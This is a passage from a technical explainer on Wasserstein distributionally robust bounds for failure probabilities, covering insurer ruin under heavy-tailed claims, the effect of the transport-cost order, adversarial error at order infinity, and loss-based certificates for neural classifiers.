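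| Starting capital u | Ruin probability, Brownian model | Reduced capital ũ | Worst-case ruin probability | Large-deviation approximation | Worst case ÷ large-deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0518 | 28.23 | 0.2294 | 0.0156 | 14.7 |
| 100 | 0.000426 | 50.78 | 0.0488 | 0.0040 | 12.3 |
| 150 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 62.76 | 0.0184 | 0.0017 | 10.7 |
| 200 | 5.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 69.40 | 0.0102 | 0.00094 | 10.8 |
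| 250 | 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 74.29 | 0.0065 | 0.00059 | 11.0 |

At u = 200 the Brownian model gives a ruin probability of one in twenty billion. The large-deviation figure is nearly twenty million times higher, and a rough calculation shows why. The insurer expects about 100 claims, and each exceeds 200, the entire starting capital, with probability 200^(−2.2), or about 0.0000087. The chance that at least one does is therefore about 0.0009. The Brownian model omits this kind of ruin because its paths can reach zero only through an accumulation of ordinary fluctuations.

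Blanchet and Murthy say that to keep the ruin probability below 1%, the insurer needs capital of at least 60 under the Brownian model and about 200 in the worst case. The 60 looks like a slip, because the Brownian formula gives a ruin probability of 2.3% at 60. The table's row for u = 200 implies 1.02% at 69.40, so the Brownian requirement is about 70, and the worst case nearly triples it. Blanchet and Murthy note that insurers who doubt their models often multiply premiums or capital by three or four, a markup known as the "hysteria factor". They offer the worst case as a principled way to choose that factor.

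At a tolerance of 1%, however, it isn't clear that the Brownian model is too optimistic. Its ruin probability and the large-deviation approximation both fall below 1% somewhere between u = 50 and u = 100, though this is weak evidence because the approximation is least reliable at such low capital. The model is too optimistic at stricter tolerances. For a ruin probability of 0.1%, it gives a required capital of about 92, compared with about 195 under the large-deviation approximation.

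### Why the worst case falls so slowly

For capital of 150 or more, the worst-case probability is about eleven times the large-deviation figure. Blanchet and Murthy describe it as conservative but of the correct order of magnitude. How far this would apply to other kinds of claims depends on how the worst case behaves when the capital u is large.

Every path starts at u, so no path is further than u from ruin. At order 2, moving a share q of the probability to ruin costs at most qu², and the adversary can therefore always achieve

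worst-case ruin probability ≥ ρ²/u²,

up to a maximum of 1. This bound doesn't involve the premium. To get the worst case below 1%, the insurer needs capital of at least 10ρ, however much it charges. Blanchet and Murthy see the same thing in their numerical results: in the Brownian model a high enough premium can stand in for capital, but in the worst case it can't. They consider this realistic for claims with heavy tails, because a few large claims can arrive before the insurer has collected much premium.

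*Distributionally robust tail bounds based on Wasserstein distance and f-divergence* (Birghila, Aigner and Engelke, 2021) proves a related result for a single random loss. It uses the Wasserstein distance of order 1 and measures the distance between losses y and z as |y^s − z^s|, for some s of 1 or more. If the nominal probability of a loss above x falls like a power of x with an exponent greater than s, the worst-case probability behaves like ρ/x^s for large x, regardless of the nominal exponent. When x is very large, almost all the nominal mass is at a distance of about x^s from the threshold x, so a budget of ρ can move a share of about ρ/x^s over it.

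In the ruin example, the worst case eventually falls like u^(−2), and the chance of one ruinous claim falls like u^(−2.2). These rates are close because the example uses p = 2 and a Pareto exponent of 2.2. If large claims were much rarer, the true ruin probability would fall far faster than the worst case. The estimated budget would also be smaller, but with enough capital the worst case would still be many orders of magnitude too high. The good agreement in the table is therefore little evidence that the worst case would be close to the true ruin probability for insurers with lighter-tailed claims.

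### Estimating the budget from claims

The budget should be large enough for the ball around the Brownian model to contain the real reserve process. To bound the transport cost between the two, Blanchet and Murthy look for a coupling that keeps the paths close together. They use a construction that Davar Khoshnevisan published in 1993, which builds a path of the claims process out of a Brownian path:

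- Follow a simulated Brownian path until it has dropped from its recent peak by the size of the first recorded claim.
- Replace that gradual drop with a sudden jump of the same size, and replace the path before it with its running maximum.
- Carry on from the bottom of the drop with the second claim, then the third, and so on.
- Adjust the clock so that the stretches between jumps rise at a steady rate, as a reserve does between claims.

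Each simulation yields a pair of paths. The average squared distance between paired paths, taken over many simulations, estimates the expected squared distance under the coupling. A confidence interval from the central limit theorem adds a margin for sampling error.

The last step is unsafe with these claims. A Brownian path is continuous, so when the claims process jumps by J, the two paths must be at least J/2 apart just before or just after the jump under any coupling, and the squared distance is at least J²/4. For a Pareto exponent of 2.2, J² has a finite mean but infinite variance, so the usual central limit theorem, which requires finite variance, does not apply. Most samples contain none of the very large claims that contribute much of the mean, so the estimate will usually be too low.

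The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the true distance. Among about 100 such claims, the square of the largest averages about 690. The average squared distance under any coupling is therefore at least 690/4 ≈ 173, so the real process is at least √173 ≈ 13.1 from the Brownian model in W₂.

Blanchet and Murthy never state the value of ρ, but each row of their table implies one, because ρ² must equal the average squared distance that the adversary moves the paths. At u = 50, the adversary moves 0.2294 − 0.0518 = 0.178 of the probability, and no part of it further than 50 − 28.23 = 21.77. So ρ² is at most 0.178 × 21.77² ≈ 84, and ρ is at most 9.2. The full calculation with the Brownian formula gives a ρ of about 6 at u = 50, 12 at u = 200 and 13 at u = 250.

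The rows thus use different budgets, which the paper does not explain. In every row but the last, the ball is too small to contain the claims process it is meant to cover. The worst-case figures exceed the large-deviation ones in every row, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this at these budgets. If every row used the budget implied at u = 200, the worst case at u = 50 would be about 39% instead of 23%, and the ratio in the last column would fall much more steeply as capital grows.

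The capital requirement is about as sensitive. The figure of 200 is for a ρ of about 12, and with the ρ of about 6 from the first row, roughly 140 would be enough. Blanchet and Murthy suggest another way to choose the budget, without the coupling. Each capital requirement that an insurer and its regulator have agreed on in the past implies a budget, the largest at which that capital keeps the worst-case ruin probability within the regulator's limit. The insurer can then use a quantile of these implied budgets, with a higher quantile being more cautious. Such a budget reflects how much caution the two sides have accepted before, and it may have little to do with how far the model is from the truth.

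## Inputs spread evenly up to a failure threshold: the order of the transport cost

The calculation for the ten test inputs used order 1, and Blanchet and Murthy used order 2 for the insurer. Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, give an example simple enough to solve at every order, so it shows how much the choice matters. The inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the system fails at 1 and above. An input x below 1 has d(x) = 1 − x, so the distances to failure are also uniform between 0 and 1. The nominal failure rate is zero, because the single point 1 has probability zero.

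### The worst case at every order

The adversary moves every input within some cutoff t of the threshold to the point 1. These inputs make up a share t of the total, and the average p-th power of the distance moved is

∫₀ᵗ sᵖ ds = t^(p+1)/(p+1).

Setting this equal to ρ^p and solving for t gives

worst-case failure probability = t = (p+1)^(1/(p+1)) ρ^(p/(p+1)).

The formula holds until t reaches 1, which happens at ρ = 0.5 for order 1 and at ρ = 0.58 for order 2. As the order p grows, the first factor and the exponent of ρ both tend to 1, so the worst-case failure probability tends to ρ.

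| Order p | Worst case | At ρ = 0.01 | At ρ = 0.0001 | Budget for a worst case of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2ρ)^(1/2) | 14.1% | 1.4% | 0.00005 |
| 2 | (3ρ²)^(1/3) | 6.7% | 0.31% | 0.00058 |
| 4 | (5ρ⁴)^(1/5) | 3.5% | 0.087% | 0.0021 |
| ∞ | ρ | 1% | 0.01% | 0.01 |

At ρ = 0.01, the worst-case failure probability is fourteen times higher at order 1 than at order ∞, and this ratio grows as the budget shrinks. Cutting the budget a hundredfold cuts the worst case a hundredfold at order ∞ but only tenfold at order 1. At any finite order, the curve of worst-case failure probability against budget is vertical at ρ = 0, because some inputs lie so close to failure that moving them adds almost nothing to the transport cost.

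### Other distributions near the boundary

Few real systems have uniform inputs, but at small budgets only the inputs near the failure region matter. Suppose that the share of inputs at a distance between 0 and t from failure is about bt when t is small. On a line, b is the density of inputs at the threshold. In more dimensions it is that density added up over the whole boundary of the failure region. Moving these inputs costs bt^(p+1)/(p+1), and setting this equal to ρ^p gives

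worst case ≈ nominal failure rate + (p+1)^(1/(p+1)) (bρ)^(p/(p+1)).

The approximation holds only if b is positive and finite and the density of distances stays close to b up to the cutoff t. If inputs thin out towards the boundary, the exponent changes. For example, when the share of inputs within distance t of failure is proportional to t², the added risk at order 1 grows like ρ^(2/3) instead of ρ^(1/2).

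The product bρ is roughly the share of working inputs within ρ of failure. If that share is 1%, the order-1 adversary can raise the failure probability by about √(2 × 0.01), or 14 percentage points.

Yang and Gao (2022), in *Wasserstein regularization for 0-1 loss functions*, study the same effect for classifiers, where the failure indicator is called the 0-1 loss. They relate the worst-case problem to one whose penalty is a polynomial in the radius of the ball and the density around the decision boundary. The penalty in the formula above also depends only on these two quantities, but with fractional powers.

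When the ball has to cover sampling error, a standard radius for continuous losses is proportional to 1/√n for n training inputs. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) shows that with this radius the worst-case loss on the sample bounds the true loss, up to a small remainder. Yang and Gao find that for the 0-1 loss a radius of smaller order is enough in most interesting cases.

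The scaling law gives a reason to choose a radius smaller than 1/√n. With n = 10,000 and b = 1, a radius of 1/√n = 0.01 adds 14 percentage points to the worst-case failure probability at order 1, while the sampling error of a measured failure rate is at most about half a point. For this penalty to shrink like 1/√n, the radius must shrink like 1/n at order 1 and like n^(−3/4) at order 2.

### What each order lets the adversary do

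Moving a share q of the inputs by a distance D takes a budget of q^(1/p) D. With ρ = 0.01, the adversary can therefore move inputs this far:

| Share of inputs moved | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 0.01 |

Order 1 limits only the average distance moved, so a few inputs can move very far. Kuhn and colleagues show that for convex losses with a finite Lipschitz constant, the adversary approaches the worst case by moving an ever smaller fraction q of the probability a distance ρ/q. With a failure indicator, the adversary gains nothing by moving inputs past the failure boundary, so it stops there. At order 2, a move twice as long uses four times as much of the transport budget. Order ∞ caps every move at ρ, so leaving some inputs in place doesn't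 let others move farther.

Staib and Jegelka (2017) observed this transition experimentally in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*. They trained classifiers of handwritten digits against adversaries of orders 2, 3, 4 and 7, all with a budget of 0.1, and recorded how far the adversary moved each training image. As the order rose, these distances concentrated around 0.1, and the classifiers' test errors approached those of a classifier trained against a one-step attack that could change every image by up to 0.1.

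### Order infinity and the usual adversarial error

Work on adversarial examples usually reports the share of inputs that an attacker can make fail by changing each one by at most ρ. For a closed failure region F, this share is P(d(X) ≤ ρ), which equals the worst-case failure probability at order ∞.

The adversary can achieve this much by moving every input with d(x) ≤ ρ to the nearest failing input and leaving the others in place. No move is longer than ρ, so the plan is within the budget.

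It can't do better. If W_∞(P, Q) ≤ ρ, then for every ε > 0 some plan turns P into Q without moving anything further than ρ + ε. All the mass that ends up in F must then come from inputs with d(x) ≤ ρ + ε, and so

Q(F) ≤ P(d(X) ≤ ρ + ε).

As ε shrinks to zero, the right side falls to P(d(X) ≤ ρ), which completes the proof.

For general losses, Staib and Jegelka state that attacking each input separately never gives a higher loss than the worst case over a Wasserstein ball of the same radius, whatever the order, and that the two losses are equal at order ∞. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, prove the equality with more attention to measurability. The highest value of a general loss within ρ of an input may be so irregular as a function of the input that its average is undefined. Pydi and Jog avoid this by letting the attacker choose each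 change at random according to a well-behaved rule. The failure indicator of a closed region does not have this problem, because d(x) is continuous. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, warn that the many definitions of adversarial risk in the literature differ subtly and that some are not rigorous.

Their 2019 theorem gives each class of inputs its own budget. At order ∞ the separate budgets make no difference when transport preserves labels, but at finite orders they do. If half the images show cats and half show dogs, an order-1 adversary with a single budget of 0.01 can move the cat images by 0.02 on average if it leaves the dog images unchanged. With a separate budget of 0.01 for each class, it can move the cat images by only 0.01 on average.

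For p < q, the inequality between power means says that for any plan

(average of ‖x − x′‖^p)^(1/p) ≤ (average of ‖x − x′‖^q)^(1/q).

A transport plan within the budget at order q is therefore also within it at any order p < q, so the Wasserstein balls shrink as the order rises. The usual adversarial error at radius ρ is thus a lower bound on the worst-case failure probability at every finite order with the same ρ.

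The earlier upper bound, which concedes every input within some distance η, becomes at order p

worst case ≤ P(d(X) ≤ η) + (ρ/η)^p.

Suppose a classifier has an adversarial error of 5% at radius 0.5, and ρ = 0.05. Its worst-case failure probability is then at most 15% at order 1 and 6% at order 2.

### The ten test inputs again

The greedy rule works at every finite order p if d^p replaces d and ρ^p replaces ρ, because raising distances to a power doesn't change their ranking. With the same budget of 0.05, the order-2 adversary can use a total squared distance of 10 × 0.05² = 0.025. Moving the second input, at distance 0.1, uses 0.01. The third, at distance 0.2, would need 0.04, so the remaining 0.015 is enough to move 37.5% of it. Counting the input that already failed, the failure rate is 23.75%.

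| Order p | Worst case at ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36.7% |
| 2 | 23.75% |
| 4 | 16.25% |
| 10 | 10.1% |
| ∞ | 10% |

At order ∞ the adversary cannot raise the failure probability above 10%, because the nearest working input is 0.1 from failure and no move can exceed 0.05. At finite orders p of 4 or more, it can move only part of the probability on that nearest input into failure. The worst case is then 10% plus (0.05/0.1)^p, which approaches 10% as p grows but never reaches it.

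The budget at which all ten inputs fail rises from 0.69 at order 1 to 0.92 at order 2 (the root mean square distance to failure) and 2.0 at order ∞ (the largest distance).

### When failures have to be rare

Consider a system that fails on one input in a million, with every other input at least η away from failure. If we concede only the inputs that already fail, the same bound gives

worst case ≤ 10⁻⁶ + (ρ/η)^p.

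The bound is exact if enough of the probability lies at distance η. To guarantee an added risk of at most 10⁻⁶, η must be at least ρ × 10^(6/p):

| Order p | Required distance η |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 ρ |
| 2 | 1,000 ρ |
| 3 | 100 ρ |
| 6 | 10 ρ |
| ∞ | anything above ρ |

In many applications, no input can be a million budgets away from failure. For example, colour images of 32 by 32 pixels have 3,072 values between 0 and 1, so no two are more than √3072 ≈ 55 apart in Euclidean distance. With ρ = 0.01, meeting the target at order 1 would require a distance of 10,000. If a classifier uses at least two labels, every image lies within 55 of one it would get wrong, so the order-1 worst case is at least 0.01/55, or about 0.00018, however good the classifier is. This is 180 times the target. Order 2 requires a distance of 10, which is equivalent to changing every pixel value by 0.18. At order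 ∞, any distance above 0.01 is enough.

The same reasoning shows that, at a finite order and with any positive budget ρ, the worst-case failure probability is positive if failure is reachable. Suppose that a share q > 0 of the inputs lies within a finite distance D of the failure region. The adversary can then move at least the smaller of q and (ρ/D)^p of the inputs to failure. Only an infinite transport cost can rule failure out at a finite order, whereas at order ∞ the worst case is zero if no input lies within ρ of failure.

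Birghila and colleagues attribute the corresponding effect for large losses to the Wasserstein distance itself, because two distributions can be arbitrarily close in that distance yet have tails that fall at very different rates. At order 1, moving a millionth of the probability by a distance of 1 takes a budget of only a millionth, so a small ball barely constrains the probability of events that rare.

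Whether this counts against order 1 depends on the application. If a loose connector can turn one image in a million into static, the system may fail on that image, and a good model of the shift should include that fault. But an order-1 ball wide enough to include an ordinary small drift also includes far more damaging faults, so it can't be used to certify a one-in-a-million failure rate, even if those faults can't occur in practice.

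### Samples and continuous distributions at very small budgets

The uniform example has inputs at every distance from failure, however small. A sample of n inputs from the same distribution has a nearest one, at some distance η, and nothing closer. While the adversary is still paying for that input, Lee and Raginsky's worst case for the sample is

(ρ/η)^p, for ρ ≤ η n^(−1/p).

Ho-Nguyen and Wright's formula for small budgets is the order-1 case. At order p, the worst-case failure probability initially grows like ρ^p for the sample and like ρ^(p/(p+1)) for the continuous distribution. At order 2, the sample's curve starts out flat, like ρ², while the continuous distribution's curve starts out vertical, like ρ^(2/3).

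With 10,000 inputs, the nearest one is typically about 0.0001 from the threshold, so at order 1 the small-budget formula applies up to ρ = 10⁻⁸. At ρ = 10⁻¹⁰, the formula gives a worst-case failure probability of one in a million, but the true value for the uniform distribution is 14 in a million. As the budget grows, the adversary moves more of the sample, and the gap between the nearest input and the threshold matters less. At ρ = 0.01, the adversary moves about 1,400 of the 10,000 inputs, and the calculations for the sample and the uniform distribution both give about 14%.

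In most applications the difference is too small to matter, since it appears at failure probabilities of around 1/n or less, which a test set of n inputs can't resolve anyway. When losses are large or failures have to be rare, it does matter. Lee and Raginsky use the example to compare two decision rules:

- Rule A loses 1 on every input.
- Rule B loses nothing below the threshold and a large amount α from there upwards.

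Let α = 100, p = 1 and ρ = 0.0001. The true worst-case loss of rule B is 100 × 1.41% = 1.41, so rule A is safer. But a designer with a sample of 100 inputs will prefer rule B whenever all of them are more than 0.01 from the threshold, which happens with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%.

For rare failures, this difference makes it unsafe to rely on the assumption that every working input is at least η from failure, which no finite test set can establish for the distribution it came from. If the inputs instead have density b right up to the boundary, keeping the added risk to one in a million requires a budget of at most 5 × 10⁻¹³/b at order 1, 6 × 10⁻¹⁰/b at order 2 and 10⁻⁶/b at order ∞. Order ∞ still allows by far the largest budget, but it too must now be tiny.

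### Matching the order to the shift

The Wasserstein distance of a given real shift depends on the order, so each order needs a different budget ρ to cover that shift. Comparing orders at the same ρ doesn't account for this, and it makes order ∞ look best because its worst-case failure probability is always the lowest.

Suppose a classifier's images have distances to failure spread evenly between 0 and 1, and consider two shifts. In the first, a drifting sensor changes every image by the same vector of length 0.01. The mean image also moves by 0.01, so no transport plan can have a smaller average move, and the Wasserstein distance is 0.01 at every order. In the second, a fault changes one image in 10,000 by 0.5 and leaves it at least that far from every normal image. The Wasserstein distance of order p is then 0.5 × (1/10,000)^(1/p).

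| Order p | Budget to cover the drift | Worst case | Budget to cover the fault | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 14.1% | 0.00005 | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 6.7% | 0.005 | 4.2% |
| ∞ | 0.01 | 1% | 0.5 | 50% |

The drift can add at most 1 percentage point to the failure rate, and the fault at most 0.01 points. The order-∞ bound is exact for the drift but useless for the fault. Order 1 gives the best bound of the three for the fault, but it still overstates the added risk a hundredfold. If engineers know that a share q of the inputs may change arbitrarily while the others move by at most ρ, they can bound the failure rate by P(d(X) ≤ ρ) + q without choosing an order. This bound is 1.01% for the two shifts together.

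Order 1 suits shifts in which a few inputs change a lot, and its budget is easy to interpret as an average distance. It also suits changes in the mix of inputs. If a classifier sees slightly more night scenes of cats and slightly fewer day scenes, the order-1 distance is at most the share that changed times the typical distance between the two kinds of scene. The drawbacks are that the worst-case failure probability is high at small budgets and that it is nearly impossible to certify that failures are rare.

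Random noise is a good reason to use order 2. Adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to each of m pixel values moves an image by a root mean square distance of σ√m, so the order-2 distance is at most σ√m. If the noise is normally distributed and the original pixel values have a limited range, the order-∞ distance is infinite. Order 2 is also convenient for training, although that does not make it a better description of what happens to the inputs. As Ho-Nguyen and Wright note, Sinha and colleagues prove that their method converges for smooth losses when the cost is strongly convex, a condition that the squared distance satisfies and the plain distance does not.

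Engineers can estimate a finite-order budget from unlabelled inputs collected under the new conditions. Lee and Raginsky compute the Wasserstein distance between the old and new inputs and add a margin for sampling error. Their method assumes that a fixed, invertible transformation, such as sensor drift, turned the old inputs into the new ones at the lowest possible transport cost, and that labels still depend on the underlying inputs in the same way.

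Order ∞ naturally models an attacker who can alter every file but must keep each change too small to notice. Engineers can check each input separately, since changing one input doesn't reduce how much another can change. In Staib and Jegelka's experiments, the classifier trained with a repeated attack on each image separately had the lowest error when tested against that kind of attack. They suggest that their finite-order training may not have reached its optimum, or may have sacrificed some resistance to this attack to counter a stronger adversary.

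The weakness of order ∞ is that a tiny share of the inputs can determine the budget. If day and night scenes of cats lie at least 1 apart, and the share of night scenes rises from 50% to 50.1%, some probability has to cross the gap, so the order-∞ distance is at least 1, while the order-1 distance could be as low as 0.001. Order ∞ also treats the cap as a hard limit. With ρ = 0.01, an input at distance 0.0101 from failure counts as completely safe, even if every other working input is at that distance too.

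## Classifiers certified on average loss: Lipschitz bounds and failure indicators

Nobody can compute the distances to failure for most neural networks, so many certificates bound the average loss instead. The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the true label. It is near zero for a confident correct answer and grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Classifiers with a low average loss tend to fail rarely, but a bound on the failure probability derived from a bound on the loss can be very loose.

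### The Lipschitz bound

Suppose that a loss has Lipschitz constant L, so that its values at two inputs with the same label differ by at most L times the distance between them. Take any distribution Q with W₁(P, Q) ≤ ρ, and a transport plan that turns P into Q with an average move of at most ρ. Mass that moves from x to x′ changes its loss by at most L‖x − x′‖. Averaging over the plan gives

average loss under Q ≤ average loss under P + Lρ.

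With L = 2 and ρ = 0.05, the average loss rises by at most 0.1, wherever the inputs lie. The bound also holds for Wasserstein balls of every higher order, because those balls are smaller.

This bound is exact for linear classifiers and many common losses. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2019) shows that the extra term is then a common regularization penalty on large weights, used to prevent overfitting. For neural networks, a similar penalty only approximates the worst case.

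When the loss is not convex, the bound can be too high at every budget. *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025), an early version of *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, gives a one-dimensional example. The loss is |x| up to |x| = 1 and rises half as fast beyond that, and the only test input is at x = 2. The steepest slope is 1, so the bound allows the loss to rise by ρ. But the steep part is closer to zero, where the loss is lower. To raise the loss, an adversary has to move outwards, where the slope is 1/2, so the true rise is ρ/2.

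The bound doesn't apply to the failure indicator, because no finite Lipschitz constant L is large enough for every pair of inputs. If a system fails at 7 and above, the inputs 6.999 and 7 are 0.001 apart and their indicators differ by 1, so L would have to be at least 1,000. For 6.999999 and 7, it would have to be at least a million. If all the test inputs are at 6.999, the jump in the indicator lets a budget of 0.001 raise the failure rate from zero to 100%.

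Cross-entropy hardly changes when an input crosses the decision boundary. With two labels, if the probability of the true one drops from 50.1% to 49.9%, the classifier's answer goes from right to wrong, but the loss rises only from 0.691 to 0.695.

### Training with a penalty on perturbed inputs

For neural networks, an early and influential certificate on average loss came from Sinha and colleagues in 2017. Finding the worst distribution within a fixed budget was intractable for the networks they had in mind, so they charged the adversary a price for distance instead. They fix a number λ and, for each training image x with label y, look for the altered image x′ that maximizes

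ℓ(x′, y) − λ‖x′ − x‖²,

where ℓ is the loss. The maximum is the surrogate loss φ_λ(x, y), and training tries to make its average small. In practice, each training step starts from an ordinary image, takes 15 gradient steps uphill on this expression, and then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered image. Training takes five to ten times as long as usual, which is typical of adversarial training.

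The uphill search is reliable only if the loss is smooth. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the image has Lipschitz constant M. Then M limits how sharply the loss can curve upwards, while the penalty curves the whole expression downwards. If λ is larger than M, the expression curves downwards everywhere, so it has a single peak and gradient ascent climbs to it. ReLU units have a kink where the gradient jumps, so a network built from them generally has no finite M. Sinha and colleagues use exponential linear units instead, which bend smoothly.

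A large λ penalizes distance heavily and keeps the altered images close to the originals, so the guarantee covers only small budgets. With a smaller λ the algorithm still runs, but the search may stop at a local maximum and miss the worst alteration.

### The certificate and the adversary behind it

For any λ ≥ 0, the highest average loss over all distributions Q with W₂(P, Q) ≤ ρ is at most

λρ² + average of φ_λ under P.

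This is the insurer's dual formula with a general loss in place of the failure indicator, and Sinha and colleagues write γ for λ. They add a term for sampling error so that the bound covers the unknown distribution behind the training data. This term grows with the complexity of the network, and they concede that it may be too large for security-critical uses. The term is unnecessary if the test set itself is the nominal distribution.

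For a given λ, the certificate is exact when the budget ρ equals the root mean square distance by which the search moves the images. The average surrogate loss is then the average loss on the altered images minus λρ², so adding λρ² leaves only the average loss on those images. Their distribution is within the budget, so the worst-case average loss is at least this large.

A toy classifier shows how little a certificate on average loss can reveal about failures. The classifier has two labels and takes a single number x as input. The true label's score exceeds the other label's by x, so the classifier fails when x ≤ 0. All the test inputs are at x = 1, where the cross-entropy, log(1 + e^(−x)), is 0.313. With λ = 1, the search moves every input from 1 to 0.85, where the loss is 0.356. This certifies that no shift within an order-2 Wasserstein distance of 0.15 raises the average loss above 0.356.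 The bound is exact, because moving every input to 0.85 reaches it.

The shift that attains this loss causes no failures, because the classifier is still correct at 0.85. An adversary who wants failures would use the same budget to move about 2.2% of the probability to 0 and leave the rest in place. That shift raises the average loss only to 0.322, which is less than the first shift does.

### What the experiments measured

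The main experiment used MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. Sinha and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and three existing kinds of adversarial training. All five networks classified at least 99% of the unaltered test images correctly. When they attacked the test images with repeated gradient steps, the four adversarially trained networks made fewer errors than the ordinary one. The new method matched or beat the others against attacks too small to notice but did worse against large ones, especially when the attack limited the largest change to any pixel.

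The researchers also found that the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images. When they halved λ to train against a stronger adversary, the condition failed for more than 10% of the images, and they call the method in that range a heuristic like its competitors.

In the paper's plots, the certificate is close to the measured worst-case loss near the budget used in training, but the plotted certificate omits the sampling term. The misclassification rates come from attacks, so they are only lower bounds. The only way to get an upper bound from the paper is to convert the loss certificate.

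Another experiment changed the physical conditions of a task in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps. Under the original conditions, both the ordinary controller and one trained against perturbed states lasted all 400 steps. With gravity five times as strong, the ordinary controller lasted 190 steps on average and the robust one 398. With a pole twice as heavy, they lasted 150 and 334 steps on average. These results are encouraging, but they cover only a few chosen shifts and do not bound performance under the worst one.

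### Later certificates

The early, October 2025 version of the paper by Le and colleagues sharpens the Lipschitz bound for networks with ReLU units. Such a network divides the input space into regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The steepest region therefore determines how fast the scores can change. For Euclidean distance and cross-entropy, the constant L is √2 times the largest factor by which any region's linear map stretches a change in the input.

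They also derive a lower bound on the worst-case loss from the fastest rate at which a wrong label's score can gain on the true label's score along a direction that an input can follow forever without leaving its region. At order 1, the adversary can exploit such a direction by moving a tiny share of the probability very far. In an example with two inputs, two labels and eight hidden units, the upper and lower bounds are equal, so the worst-case average loss is known exactly. Checking every region is impractical for larger networks. The upper bound still holds for real images, but the lower bound doesn't, because pixel values are bounded and no direction goes on forever.

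A network can also learn to resist perturbations of its training images without becoming as robust on new ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, find that this happens in Wasserstein-robust training. After a certain point, usually soon after the first cut in the learning rate, further training makes the network less robust on test images. They enlarge the ball by letting the adversary, after moving probability within the Wasserstein budget, also shift to any distribution within a Kullback-Leibler budget γ. They report that this reduces the overfitting considerably.

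Liu and colleagues also prove that, with high probability, the true average loss is no higher than the worst case over the enlarged ball around the sample. With n training inputs, the guarantee is informative only if nγ exceeds m log(4/δ), where m is the number of balls of radius δ needed to cover the space of inputs. They argue that m is manageable because images vary in far fewer dimensions than they have pixels, about 13 for MNIST. But covering a 13-dimensional ball with balls of a fifth of its radius takes at least 5¹³, or over a billion. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, γ would have to exceed 20,000, and a Kullback-Leibler budget that large excludes almost no distributions. The improvement in training is therefore better supported than the guarantee. Even an informative guarantee would bound the average loss, not the failure probability, when the loss is cross-entropy.

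### Dividing by the smallest loss on a failure

The most direct conversion uses the fact that cross-entropy can't be small on a failure. When a classifier is wrong, some other label has at least as high a probability as the true one. The true label then has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least log 2, about 0.693. The loss divided by log 2 is therefore at least 1 on the failure region and never negative elsewhere, which gives

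worst-case failure probability ≤ worst-case average loss / log 2.

For a classifier with an average test loss of 0.05, L = 2 and ρ = 0.05, the average loss can reach at most 0.15, so the failure probability is at most 21.6%.

Much of such a bound can come from the loss on correctly classified inputs. A classifier that gives every true label a probability of 90% makes no errors, but its average loss is 0.105, so the bound is already 15% at zero budget. Certifying a worst-case failure probability of 1% would require the average loss plus Lρ to be below 0.007. Even at zero budget, that corresponds to a probability of about 99.3% on every true label.

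In the toy classifier, the true worst-case failure probability at order 1 and ρ = 0.05 is 5%, since the adversary can move 5% of the probability over the distance of 1 to failure. The cross-entropy there has L = 1, so the average loss can reach 0.363, and dividing by log 2 gives a bound of 52% on the failure probability. A better bound on the average loss wouldn't help, because the loss is convex and its steepness approaches 1 far to the left, so the adversary can get arbitrarily close to 0.363 by moving a very small share of the inputs very far.

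Rescaling the scores lowers the bound somewhat. Multiplying every score by the same positive number changes the loss without changing any prediction or distance to failure. A larger factor lowers the loss at the test inputs but raises the Lipschitz constant. With the best factor, about 2.94, the bound for the toy classifier is 28.6%, which is still nearly six times the true value.

### Putting a ramp over the indicator

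The Lipschitz bound itself need not lose anything if we apply it to a better function. Consider the ramp

(1 − λd(x))⁺,

which equals 1 on the failure region and falls to zero at distance 1/λ from it. By the triangle inequality, d(x) changes by at most the distance an input moves, so the ramp has Lipschitz constant λ. It also never lies below the failure indicator. For every Q with W₁(P, Q) ≤ ρ, the Lipschitz bound then gives

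Q(F) ≤ average of the ramp under Q ≤ λρ + average of the ramp under P.

The right side is the dual formula at order 1, so minimizing it over λ gives the exact worst-case failure probability. In the toy example, the ramp with λ = 1 is zero at every test input, so the bound equals the correct value, 0.05.

Cross-entropy divided by log 2 also lies above the indicator and has a finite Lipschitz constant. The ramp with the same constant is the lowest function above the indicator with that constant, so its bound is always at least as good. A ramp with slope 4.25, the same as the best rescaled cross-entropy, would lower the toy bound from 28.6% to 21.2%. The rest of the improvement comes from a gentler slope. Ho-Nguyen and Wright train linear classifiers on a ramp-shaped loss.

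The ramp requires the distances from inputs to failure, which the average loss was supposed to make unnecessary. Certified radii for the test inputs can be used instead, but they give a higher bound.

### Certified radii from score margins

A classifier's scores provide certified radii directly. Let g(x) be the score of the true label minus the highest score of any other label. The classifier fails exactly when g(x) ≤ 0, counting ties as errors. Suppose that g has Lipschitz constant K. Getting from a correctly classified x to a failing input means lowering g from g(x) to zero or less, and each unit of distance lowers it by at most K. Hence

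r(x) = g(x)/K ≤ d(x).

If an image of a cat gets a score of 4.1 for "cat" and 2.6 for the runner-up, then g = 1.5, and if K = 3, no change to the image shorter than g/K = 0.5 can make the classifier wrong. Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes g and K by the same factor, so this radius doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, which is arbitrary but affects cross-entropy.

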